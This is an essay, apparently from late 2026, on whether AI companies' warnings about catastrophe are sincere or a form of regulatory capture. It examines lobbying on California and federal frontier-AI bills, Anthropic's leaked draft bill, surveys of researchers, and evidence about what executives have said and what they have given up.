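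Hashim, who had hoped for stronger laws, thinks the three frontier AI bills under discussion in December show how far Congress has moved beyond vague statements that it must do something. One of them, the SAFE AI Act, was still a discussion draft, and none had become law. Democrats were due to take control of Congress in January, and several had promised in September to make AI a priority if they won. Their record in 2027 will be a better test of whether the attention lasted.

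### The political cost of warning

Attention from politicians can also be hostile. On 14 September, Trump called AI risk a hoax in a burst of posts and asked why the heads of AI companies would ever want regulation (Stan, 2026, *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*). He also wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong, smart president. Scribner reported in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs* (2026) that this was his third attack on calls for safety rules in three days.

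He singled out Dario Amodei, whom he mockingly called a "perfect little angel". Ten days later, *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) described an effort by the president's supporters to make Amodei the face of AI "doomerism". *Amodei critics target Trump with hit piece before White House dinner* (Curi, 2026) reported that, shortly before a White House dinner that month, Amodei's critics prepared a briefing meant to make him look bad. The attacks are fairly clearly connected to his warnings, because they closely followed his call for a slowdown and were largely about it.

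Official measures could hurt Anthropic far more than insults, but they are less closely connected to the warnings. Stanciuc lists several disputes with the government that the company disclosed to investors in October. The Pentagon had designated it a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that the military considers unsafe to rely on, and Anthropic was asking a full appeals court to rehear its challenge. The Commerce Department might bring back export controls. The Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry, and Anthropic's deals with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Broadcom could attract antitrust scrutiny.

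The Pentagon dispute arose because Anthropic wanted to limit how the military could use its models. A company that had never warned about extinction could have received the same designation for insisting on the same limits. Perhaps Anthropic's warnings annoyed officials and made them less willing to compromise, and internal documents might show this if the lawsuit makes them public. Without such documents, the designation is poor evidence that the government punishes people for warning about AI.

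Export controls are even harder to interpret, because an official might restrict Anthropic's sales abroad either to hurt the company or because they believed its models were as dangerous as it said. The antitrust risk is easier to explain, since Anthropic's large deals with so many technology giants would interest regulators whatever its chief executive wrote in his essays.

The day after Coxon's post, OpenAI said it was pushing for mandatory national safety requirements. The president and his allies still concentrated on Amodei, which suggests that calling for rules was not enough by itself to draw punishment from the administration. Anthropic had funded a group that supports regulation and was already fighting the Pentagon in court, so its political position may have mattered more than the content of its warnings. With only a handful of frontier developers, rough comparisons like this are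 about the best evidence available.

Such hostility could also affect what other people say. An executive who has watched the president mock Amodei may keep quiet about a danger, and outsiders could mistake that silence for confidence. Republican lawmakers face a similar choice, because calling for safety rules now means disagreeing with a president of their own party. *How new issues become polarized*, which draws on a survey of 129 state legislators in 44 states, reports that early American AI policy seemed to have support from both parties. Of the three frontier bills in Congress in December 2026, only the SAFE AI Act had a Republican backer, Representative Celeste Maloy.

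## Do the rules that follow favour the companies that warned?

David Sacks said Anthropic was scaring the government into rules that its smaller rivals could not afford. By December 2026, California, New York and Illinois had laws on frontier AI, and Congress was considering several bills. We can therefore check his accusation against what the rules contain and what the companies asked for.

For Sacks to be right, a company's warnings must have helped to produce a rule, the rule must cost the company's rivals more than it costs the company, and the company must have wanted that result. There is little evidence so far that warnings produce rules, at least in Congress. If a rule exempts small rivals, it doesn't shut them out. A company that lobbied against a rule is very unlikely to have been using it to get rid of competitors.

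Other critics use "capture" to mean almost the opposite. Kayser-Bril, for example, thinks warnings help companies to get weak rules. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes a definition by the economist Ernesto Dal Bó that covers both meanings. He defines capture as how "special interests affect state intervention in any of its forms". An accuser who used the word so broadly could count both a company's support for a strict bill and its opposition as capture, so nothing the company did could prove the accuser wrong. It is better to ask separately whether companies seek strict rules to exclude rivals and whether they seek weak rules to protect themselves, because evidence against one charge is often evidence for the other.

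### How a rule can favour a large company

Some compliance costs are about the same for every company. For example, a law might require each AI developer to spend $5 million a year on audits and paperwork.

| | Large company | Small company |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $10 billion | $20 million |
| Cost of the rule | $5 million | $5 million |
| Cost as a share of revenue | 0.05% | 25% |
| Share if the law exempts companies with revenue under $500 million | 0.05% | 0% |

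Without an exemption, the rule could ruin the small company but would cost the large one very little. Anthropic would pay about 0.006% of its revenue, at the October level. With the exemption, only the large company pays, so whether the audit hurts start-ups depends on whether the bill exempts them.

Waiting for a licence can also hurt small companies. A start-up with $25 million in the bank that spends $10 million a month would run out of money during a three-month wait for approval, whereas an established company could live on revenue from the products it already sells.

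Exempting small companies doesn't help every rival, though. A duty to be able to withdraw a dangerous model would still stop a large company such as Meta from releasing open weights, so the exemption would answer Sacks's version of the accusation but not LeCun's.

Companies can also shape rules by advising on them. *Law Proofing the Future* argues that lawmakers who know little about a technology turn for expertise to the dominant companies, which have their own interests. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that regulatory capture can happen without corruption. It also points out that AI threatens the incomes of lawyers, doctors, universities and media companies, and that these groups could try to influence an AI regulator to protect themselves at the AI companies' expense.

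Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy about how the industry influences policy. Agenda-setting, or influence over which problems officials take up, came up in 15 interviews, and direct advocacy in 13. The industry's influence on academics came up in ten, and its control over the information officials receive in nine. Officials' deference to high-status people in the industry and the industry's influence on the media each came up in seven.

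The experts mainly feared that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or regulation that overemphasised some goals at the expense of others. Sacks's fear, that heavy rules would crush start-ups, was not their main concern. The interviews show what 17 informed people believed in 2024, but they can't establish that the industry caused any particular rule to change. Companies can also set an agenda through private meetings with senators, not only through public warnings.

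### What the companies lobbied for

OpenAI's record in Europe fits the charge of seeking weak rules. In June 2023 TIME published documents showing that the company had lobbied the European Commission over the draft AI Act in 2022. It argued that general-purpose models such as GPT-3 should not automatically count as "high risk", a category with strict duties. The text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 included several of the changes OpenAI wanted.

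OpenAI wrote that paper before it released ChatGPT and before the best-known warnings, so it wasn't contradicting them at the time. Altman came closer to contradicting himself in May 2023. Eight days after proposing licences for powerful models at his Senate hearing, he said in London that OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it couldn't comply with the AI Act. Two days later he said it had no plans to leave. He could have honestly supported licensing and objected to the Act, since the licences he proposed were for the most capable models and the European rules would have covered products OpenAI was already selling. But the critics would also expect a company to accept strict rules for future models and resist them for current ones.

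California provided a better test in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill would have required developers to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut their models down. It applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 calculations, so hardly any start-ups would have had to comply, except those that spent heavily on modifying a covered model. OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that the federal government should regulate frontier AI. Meta and Andreessen's firm also opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

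OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which is odd if it wanted strict rules as a barrier against competitors. The company had asked for licences before any bill existed, then objected to this arguably milder bill when it was close to becoming law. But the people who warn don't always agree with their employers. At least 113 current and former employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI, signed a letter asking Newsom to approve the bill. Elon Musk also supported it, although it would probably have covered his own company.

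Anthropic took a middle position. It asked State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, for substantial changes, including removing the state's power to penalise developers for poor precautions before any catastrophe had happened. Wiener made several of them, and Amodei then wrote that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs". A company trying to burden its rivals would have had little reason to weaken the bill. Anthropic's actions are consistent with wanting to limit its own obligations, but also with sincerely thinking the first version was badly designed.

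Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, became law in September 2025. *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, from his office, describes it as a transparency measure for "the largest AI companies". The companies must publish their safety policies and report serious incidents, and the heaviest duties apply only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Anthropic endorsed the bill three weeks before Newsom signed it. In August, OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat companies that met certain federal or European commitments as complying with California's rules.

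Anthropic gave up little by supporting SB 53, because the company already published a safety policy. The law couldn't shut out many small competitors, since it exempts them from most of its requirements. The law may have put pressure on large rivals that disclosed less, but most of them had also published safety policies by then.

| Rule | OpenAI | Anthropic | Which charge does this fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
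| EU AI Act | Lobbied against a "high risk" label for general-purpose models | | Seeking weak rules |
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Opposed | Sought changes, then gave cautious support | Seeking weak rules, more clearly for OpenAI |
| SB 53 (law 2025) | Asked for an alternative way to comply | Endorsed | Neither strongly, since the law is mild and spares small companies |

Political spending is harder to interpret. Greg Brockman of OpenAI helps to finance Leading the Future, a fund that opposes strict regulation. The fund's first target was Alex Bores, who had sponsored RAISE, New York's law on frontier AI. Hashim and colleagues report that in early December 2026 Brockman and Altman called for standards to ensure that people "remain in control of the future". The donations are Brockman's own, not OpenAI's, and the fund says it wants one national law instead of many state ones. Still, one test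 of Brockman's call for standards is whether his money has helped to pass any binding ones.

Anthropic's $20 million went to the other side, in support of regulation. This counts against any theory that the companies that warn act as a bloc. Sacks's charge fits Anthropic's donation better than Brockman's, while the charge of seeking weak rules fits Brockman's better.

### Amodei's essay and Anthropic's draft bill

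In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay published in June, Amodei (2026) explains why he preferred mild laws until recently. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take or how to test for them, so laws written too early might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. Anthropic therefore backed transparency, and he credits the company with helping to pass SB 53, RAISE and a similar law in Illinois, SB 315. The argument is reasonable, but it was also convenient for a company that had just begun to earn serious money.

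By June he thought transparency was no longer enough. He compared AI models to airplanes and wanted a system like the Federal Aviation Administration's, in which the government would require tests and audits and could block or reverse the release of a model that failed them. He said Anthropic would put "substantial financial backing" behind its proposals.

Four months later, on 16 October, Politico published a leaked confidential draft bill that Anthropic's representatives had been showing to offices in Congress, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or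 a model escaping its developer's control.

Independent evaluators would test the companies and their models, and have to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. The companies could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. Hashim (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the evaluators could also certify themselves. He quotes the lawyer Charlie Bullock, who expects auditors to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price".

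To stop a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would owe no deference to the department or to the evaluators. The court would have to consider how an order would hurt the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode noted that nothing would require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model on the market.

The draft would also have overridden the three state laws that Amodei had listed in June among Anthropic's achievements. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could never have set standards for the evaluators or decided what counts as a safe model. Any stronger rule would have needed another act of Congress.

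This draft fits poorly with Sacks's theory that Anthropic was trying to exclude competitors. A small company could have hired a cheap, self-certified auditor, and every large developer would have gained from the limits on the government's power to stop a release. The draft is much better evidence that Anthropic wanted to protect itself and the rest of the industry.

After its dispute with the Pentagon and the president's attacks on Amodei, Anthropic had reason to fear a government with broad powers to block models. A company sincerely worried about AI could still want a judge to check an official who might act out of spite. Hashim accepts that this explains much of the draft, but he thinks the company put its own protection ahead of the public's. He also thinks the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on security at AI companies, models that escape containment and automated AI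 research.

Anthropic defended the draft as an early and partial translation of its June proposals. Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team, said that it did not include everything the company wants in law, and that some of Amodei's newer ideas were not ready to become legislation. He promised to revise the language on state laws. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replies that a draft still matters as a starting point for negotiation, and that offering this one as late as September showed what kind of compromise Anthropic would accept.

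Mowshowitz's argument is stronger. Lawmakers who receive a finished text from the company best known for safety may reasonably assume that it is among the stricter proposals in the debate. The draft is also better evidence than the essay of what Anthropic wanted, because the company wrote it for the people who could pass it and did not expect the public to read it.

### The bills in Congress

By December, the bills in Congress were tougher than Anthropic's draft.

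| Proposal | Who would test the models? | How could the government stop one? | Stronger state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft (October) | Self-certified evaluators, whom the companies may pay | By persuading a federal court that the danger is imminent | Overridden |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | By blocking it as dangerous, though there are no binding federal safety standards | Kept |
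| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | By refusing the approval it needs before release | Kept |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | By blocking it as unacceptably dangerous, with binding safety standards | Kept |

The FRONTIER Act is the clearest about who must comply. Its duties depend on the developer's size, and Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor of the July version, said it focused on a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance. A House draft from June, the Great American AI Act, defined a large frontier developer as one with more than $500 million in revenue the year before, according to a report carried by ArcaMax. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, describes how such a two-level system would work. Large developers would publish safety frameworks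 and undergo an audit twice a year. Smaller ones would publish a report with each new model, disclose critical safety incidents within 15 days, and be liable for knowingly false statements.

The defenders' best argument against the charge that the rules shut out competitors is that the companies that warned loudest are among the few that would face the heaviest duties, while a start-up would face little more than paperwork. The LessWrong analysis also finds a gap that favours certain rivals. A laboratory with billions from investors but no revenue, such as Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence, would not fall under the top level. SB 1047's test, based on the cost of training, could have covered it.

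The defence is weaker for the SAFE AI Act, which would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that hurt third parties. The companies with the most users would probably face the most claims, but a single $500 million judgment would destroy most start-ups and do little harm to Anthropic. Delays in the MONITOR Act's approval system could also hurt small developers more than large ones, unless small developers were exempt or officials worked quickly.

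There is some evidence that the companies' proposals influenced these bills. Senator Adam Schiff, who wrote the MONITOR Act, said on 13 September that he was glad the biggest AI companies were "clamoring for regulation". In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), he called independent monitors inside the companies one of the most promising suggestions and wanted to require every company to have them. Amodei had proposed embedded evaluators in an essay that weekend.

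But lawmakers changed the idea in ways that a company seeking lenient treatment would not have chosen. Amodei suggested evaluators from outside groups such as METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, but the SAFE AI Act would send in the government's own staff. The sponsors' announcement, the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), appeared on 19 November, eleven days before Amodei published his own outline for a law.

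In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) lists five elements for such a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a controlled pace of development at the frontier. He also announces the delay in training Anthropic's next model, but still rejects a pause in AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. His outline is much closer to the SAFE AI Act than to the bill his company had been circulating in October. He may have changed his mind as the danger grew, or decided after the leak that a mild bill would do Anthropic more harm than good.

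### Would the industry be policing itself?

Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics at George Washington University, makes the best case that the rules would favour the companies that warned. His *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) responds to Amodei's September essay. Karpf believes Amodei is sincere, but thinks his proposals all benefit Anthropic because they would make other companies adopt practices it already follows. He also notes that Anthropic, which he considers the current leader in the AI race, was not worried enough to delay its share sale.

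His most practical objection concerns pay. Amodei cited bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's staff as a precedent for embedded evaluators, but Karpf replies that banks accept such supervisors only because the government requires them to. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at about $400,000 a year. An evaluator paid a fifth of that, $80,000, for similar work at the next desk would eventually apply for a job at Anthropic. If evaluators were paid the full salary, Karpf suspects the money would come from people who had invested in Anthropic. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's accounts while earning large fees from the company.

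Karpf overstates when he writes that Amodei wants to trust the industry to regulate itself. In June Amodei had called for a government agency that could block models, and in November he outlined a law. But Karpf was right to worry about who pays the evaluators. A month after he wrote, the leaked draft turned out to let companies pay evaluators who had certified themselves.

Supporters of private auditing also have a serious argument. In statements collected by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, says that AI changes faster than any law and that fixed rules will soon be out of date. He wants "a competitive market of independent verifiers" who are accountable for what actually happens. Competition could improve or corrupt the audits, depending on what the auditors compete for. If a company can choose any auditor and the auditor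 loses nothing when a model it approved causes a disaster, Bullock's prediction seems right. If the government licenses auditors and removes those who miss dangers, they have a reason to be careful. Using government evaluators would avoid having companies pay their own inspectors, though the evaluators could still leave for better-paid jobs in the industry.

Karpf's point about who is winning matters most for the proposals to limit the speed of progress. The SAFE AI Act would let a government centre limit how fast a company's capabilities grow. Suppose the leading company's models score 100 on some scale and improve by 30 points a year, while a rival's score 80 and improve by 50. The rival would catch up in one year. If the government limited both to 20 points a year, the rival would stay 20 points behind for as long as the limit lasted. But if the limit applied only to models above 100,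 the rival would reach that level in about five months, when the leader stood at 108, and the gap would shrink to 8 points.

A speed limit could therefore protect Anthropic's lead or remove most of it, and we can't tell which from the general principle of pacing. The company's position on who the limit should cover would be more informative than another essay in favour of slowing down. Outsiders may have trouble learning that position, because American lobbying reports must list the bills a company worked on and the amount it spent, but don't have to include which side it took.

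## How can outsiders judge whether a warning is sincere?

Critics of AI warnings often infer motives from incentives. An incentive shows why someone might lie, but nearly everyone in this dispute has one, so we can't use incentives to identify who is lying. Better evidence comes from what speakers said before money was involved, whether people with nothing to sell agree, what the speakers gave up, and whether they say the same things in private and to every audience. Researchers have also tried using language models to search large collections of documents for signs of strategic talk.

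### How much can one piece of evidence tell us?

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence favours one explanation over another. Here it is the probability of seeing the evidence if the speaker is sincere, divided by the probability of seeing it if the speaker isn't. Multiplying our earlier odds that the speaker is sincere by this ratio gives the new odds.

Suppose, for illustration, that 40% of sincere AI executives warned about the danger before they could earn anything from it, and that only 10% of insincere ones did. Sincere executives would then be four times as likely to have warned early. Someone who started at even odds that an executive was sincere should move to 4 to 1, or 80%, on learning that the executive had warned early.

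Some evidence barely helps outsiders judge whether a warning is sincere. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the speed of AI development. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. A frightened employee had good reason to sign, but an unworried one could easily have signed too, because the statement committed no company to anything and some of the most senior people in the industry had signed it.

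| Evidence (invented numbers) | If sincere | If not | Likelihood ratio | Even odds become |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warned before it paid | 40% | 10% | 4 | 80% |
| Signed a statement that cost nothing | 60% | 50% | 1.2 | 55% |

The reader's starting estimate also matters. A reader who initially gave Dario Amodei a 10% chance of being sincere and accepted the ratio of 4 would end at only 31%. Karpf writes that nobody can read Amodei's September essay neutrally, because people who already trust him see responsible leadership and people who don't trust him see a huckster. We would expect this if the essay's likelihood ratio were close to one.

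### What did they say before it paid?

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) calls the marketing, distraction and regulatory-capture stories "clearly false". He isn't neutral, since he helped the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, write *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which AI may kill everyone. But his main evidence is easy to check.

On 27 October 2013, Amodei took part in a debate about the dangers of superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about them. Amodei didn't work in technology then, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In July 2017, when he worked at OpenAI, he said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that he mainly worked on safety and hoped rival developers could learn to cooperate instead of racing.

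The 2013 transcript is the better evidence, because by 2017 an AI laboratory was paying Amodei's salary. It also shows that he was concerned earlier than he suggests in his November essay, where he says he entered the field in 2014 and began working on its risks in 2016.

Sam Altman also passes this test, because in February 2015, ten months before he helped to launch OpenAI, he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He has been less consistent about regulation. In 2023 he proposed licensing to the Senate, but in May 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous". He may still have believed in the danger, but his warnings no longer reliably indicated which rules he would support.

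In 2014, Elon Musk compared building AI to summoning a demon. Legum (2026), in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, quotes him as saying in September 2026 that when many people at Anthropic and OpenAI call their models very dangerous, "I think we should believe them". His warnings have hardly changed in twelve years, but they are hard to reconcile with his decision to register xAI about two weeks before the Future of Life Institute published the pause letter that he signed.

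Consistency can be a misleading test of sincerity. Geoffrey Hinton thought until about 2023 that AI smarter than people was several decades away, then changed his mind. A strict version of the test would count this against him, although honest people change their minds when the evidence changes. Conversely, someone who sincerely believed in the danger in 2013 could have stopped believing in it but kept repeating the warning because audiences expected it.

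### Do people with nothing to sell agree?

We might suspect AI executives of inventing the danger if they were the only people who believed in it, but Alexander cites a 2024 survey in which Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of whom had no company affiliation. More than half gave AI at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and 72% wanted more priority for safety research. He also points to Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun and in 2023 began to spend much of their time warning about the danger.

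Hinton is a slightly imperfect example of independence because he worked at Google for ten years, but he gave his warnings after leaving. Bengio now leads a non-profit that raises money to build safer AI, but his warnings came first, and the organization is small by the industry's standards.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) seems at first to contradict the survey that Alexander cites. In the paper's survey, conducted in June and July 2024, thousands of researchers said what one thing worried them most about AI. Only 3% named existential risk, and another 4% named the problem of keeping AI under control or in line with human values. The most common answer was malicious use, at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs.

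The two results are compatible because the researchers answered different questions. Someone can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about fraud, which is happening now. O'Donovan and colleagues object that Grace's earlier survey, in 2023, treated researchers as forecasters and came from an organisation focused on existential risk. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the headlines that followed the survey. Grace has defended it in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, saying that misunderstandings have led people to underrate its methods.

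The wording and the choice of average also matter. Kestin and Soares report that the median answer to one version of the 2023 question was 5%, but the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high figures. A separate problem with O'Donovan and colleagues' survey is that they analysed answers from only about 4% of the researchers they wrote to (4,260 of 99,516).

These disagreements matter less for judging sincerity than they seem to. Even the 3% in the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues is roughly 110 people who named existential risk without prompting. Many researchers outside the big companies clearly hold the belief, so the companies didn't make it up. Concern may have grown since then. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

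Alexander goes further and says that people at AI companies are no more likely to raise the alarm than people outside them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of the probability of catastrophe that fit this claim: 20% from Bengio, 10–20% from Hinton, 10–25% from Amodei and 10–30% from Musk. The highest are from people without AI companies, such as Yudkowsky, at more than 95%. But these are famous people known for having an opinion, and they don't all mean the same thing by catastrophe. A better check would compare employees and academics within one survey.

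Agreement is also less informative when people have influenced each other. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reports that Paul Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI irreversibly "in the very near term". His and Amodei's views are closer to one independent opinion than to two, even though Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to found a non-profit. They wrote an early paper on AI safety together, and by Amodei's account the two of them were OpenAI's whole safety team in 2017.

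A more basic problem is that agreement from outsiders is weak evidence of any particular executive's sincerity. A cynical executive looking for a frightening story would probably pick one that respected scientists already believed. Hinton's warnings make it more plausible that Altman believes his own, but Hinton would have given them whether or not Altman believed in the danger.

### What have they given up?

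Giving up money can be a costly signal of sincerity, because someone who expects a catastrophe within a few years has less use for shares meant to fund retirement. Daniel Kokotajlo quit OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although Alexander says this could have cost him $2 million in equity. OpenAI dropped the threat to his equity after reporters exposed it, but Kokotajlo had refused before he knew that it would.

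Alexander thinks Jacob Coxon probably gave up millions as well. This is weaker evidence of sincerity, because companies usually hand over equity in instalments, so after four months at Anthropic most of what Coxon gave up would have been pay he hadn't yet earned. He also gained an audience of millions, which could benefit him later. Still, it is hard to see how resigning two months before a record share sale would have benefited someone who privately thought AI was safe.

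People who stayed at AI companies have mostly offered only statements as evidence of their sincerity. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, wrote that he would burn his equity "in a heartbeat" for a 1% higher chance of survival, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). Zeteo asked whether he and his colleagues would really do it once the IPO brought in billions. He may well mean it, but he gives up nothing by saying it, because nobody can offer him that trade.

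Anthropic's co-founders have pledged 80% of their shares to charity, which weakens the theory that they are motivated only by money. But the remaining 20% would still leave them an average of about $4 billion each, based on figures reported at the IPO, and a pledge costs them less than a completed gift.

The company's own sacrifices are harder to value. In September, Legum saw no real sign that the company was slowing its development of new models. At the end of November, the company announced that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. If that model would have added 10% to annual revenue of $81 billion, a six-week delay would cost about $0.9 billion. That is only 0.06% of the company's value at its IPO, and investors showed no sign of minding.

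The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo now leads, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The effect is so small partly because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues, as does everyone else's. This figure measures the benefit to the world, whereas the test of sincerity is how much Anthropic gives up. But we might expect a frightened company to look for a sacrifice that would postpone those capabilities for longer. The delay makes more sense as a demonstration of principles that Amodei wants to see in law, which is how he presented it.

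Anthropic has also withdrawn a promise that could have cost it far more. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind its models, arguing that stopping alone would help little while less careful rivals carried on. Even if that argument is right, a promise to pause is a costly signal only if the company keeps it when the conditions for pausing are met. Anyone who had raised their estimate of Anthropic's sincerity because of the promise should therefore have lowered it again.

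Amodei writes that Anthropic has given up revenue or part of its lead "at many points". In the same essay, he says that many recruits chose the company because of its responsible practices, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Since good engineers are scarce and expensive, some of these sacrifices probably gained Anthropic at least as much as it gave up.

Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA* ("Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness"), explains why someone who sincerely thinks AI might kill everyone might keep building it, though many people assume such a person would stop. He would prefer a global pause, but if governments fail to agree on one, he wants safety-minded companies to be ahead. They could then use their lead to do research with the most advanced models and release a safe system just before less careful rivals caught up. If careful people all quit now, they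 would give up that chance.

Someone can reject this plan and still accept that others believe in it. Continuing to build AI is therefore only weak evidence that a person's warnings are insincere, especially since many of those who think a frightened person should stop building it have already quit.

### What do they say in private?

Geoffrey Supran and Naomi Oreskes's *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications* (2017) is a good model for comparing private and public statements. They studied 187 documents that the oil company and its staff produced between 1977 and 2014: 32 internal documents, 72 peer-reviewed papers, 47 other publications and 36 advertorials (paid opinion pieces) in the New York Times. For each document, they recorded whether its writers accepted that climate change was real and caused by humans.

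Supran and Oreskes found that writers for Exxon, Mobil and ExxonMobil accepted human-caused climate change in 80% of internal documents and 83% of peer-reviewed papers, but accepted it in only 12% of advertorials and expressed doubt in 81%. ExxonMobil objected that Exxon and Mobil were separate companies until 1999, and that Supran and Oreskes had compared one company's research with the other's advertising. Supran and Oreskes later analysed more documents and concluded that each company had misled the public.

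If AI companies were exaggerating the danger, we would expect the opposite of ExxonMobil's pattern, with alarm in public and calm in private. Little of what has come out of OpenAI looks like that. In a May 2015 email, made public through Musk's lawsuit against the company, Altman told Musk he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought almost certainly not, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first.

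Alexander quotes a New Yorker article about a 2017 presentation at OpenAI. Page Hedley, whom Amodei had hired as an adviser on policy and ethics, outlined how the company might avoid a "catastrophic" arms race by building a coalition of laboratories. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, kept returning to the same questions: "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?" According to Alexander, Amodei insisted to colleagues that their work was too dangerous to release.

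Zeteo reports that Coxon gave a similar account of the industry in 2026, writing that executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, agreed that many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone. If so, some public warnings understate what the speakers believe, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the warnings are marketing.

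This evidence is still much thinner than that in the ExxonMobil study. Coxon and Turner want people to take the danger seriously, Hedley was recalling a meeting from nine years earlier, and lawyers choose exhibits that help their side. Nobody seems to have systematically coded OpenAI's internal documents and public statements. If someone did, and found that staff treated catastrophe as a serious possibility in 80% of public statements but 20% of comparable internal documents, the critics would have a strong case.

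Private documents also have audiences. Amodei's colleagues at OpenAI were rivals for influence as well as friends, and talk of danger could help one faction win an argument. Newer records may be less revealing than older ones, because executives who have seen their rivals' emails in court will probably write more carefully.

### Do they tell every audience the same thing?

Outsiders can check whether a speaker describes the risk consistently to different audiences. A speaker who tells regulators that a model is dangerous and customers that it is harmless is misleading one of them. Anthropic mostly passes this test, since its S-1 repeated its public warnings in a more cautious tone. It has also told investors about a market worth $30 trillion, according to reports that Karpf cites, while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was asking the industry to slow down. These messages are compatible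 if AI can be both very valuable and very dangerous, as Amodei has said for years.

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei (2024) explains why he talks more about AI's risks than its benefits. He writes that most of the benefits will arrive through market forces anyway, whereas what people do can greatly change the risks, so talking about the risks achieves more. He also worries that an AI company praising its own technology would sound like a propagandist, and thinks it is "bad for your soul" to spend too much time promoting what you sell. Two years later, critics were accusing him of using his warnings as propaganda.

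That essay shows that he chooses his subjects strategically, according to the effect he hopes they will have. A doctor does the same when telling a smoker about lung cancer without mentioning the pleasures of smoking. Outsiders applying the test should therefore look for contradictions, such as conflicting claims about what the same model can do, and allow for differences of emphasis.

A careful but insincere company would still keep its public statements consistent, because every public audience can read the same documents. A contradiction between what a company says in public and what it tells lawmakers privately is more informative. That is why the draft bill that Politico leaked in October damaged Anthropic's credibility more than anything in its S-1.

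### Can a language model detect strategic talk?

A company's essays, filings, testimony and posts can run to thousands of documents. Language models can score them in minutes, much faster than people can read them. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina's comparison of European consultation submissions and survey answers shows what can go wrong.

A language model scored each submission from 0 to 5 for concern about safety, concern about rights, and the importance of being able to explain an AI system's decisions. Five runs gave almost identical scores, with an agreement above 0.99 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The scores were then compared with the same organisations' survey answers on the same subjects.

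| Subject | Correlation between the model's score and the survey answer |
|---|---|
| Safety | 0.03 |
| Rights | 0.18 |
| Explaining decisions | 0.10 |

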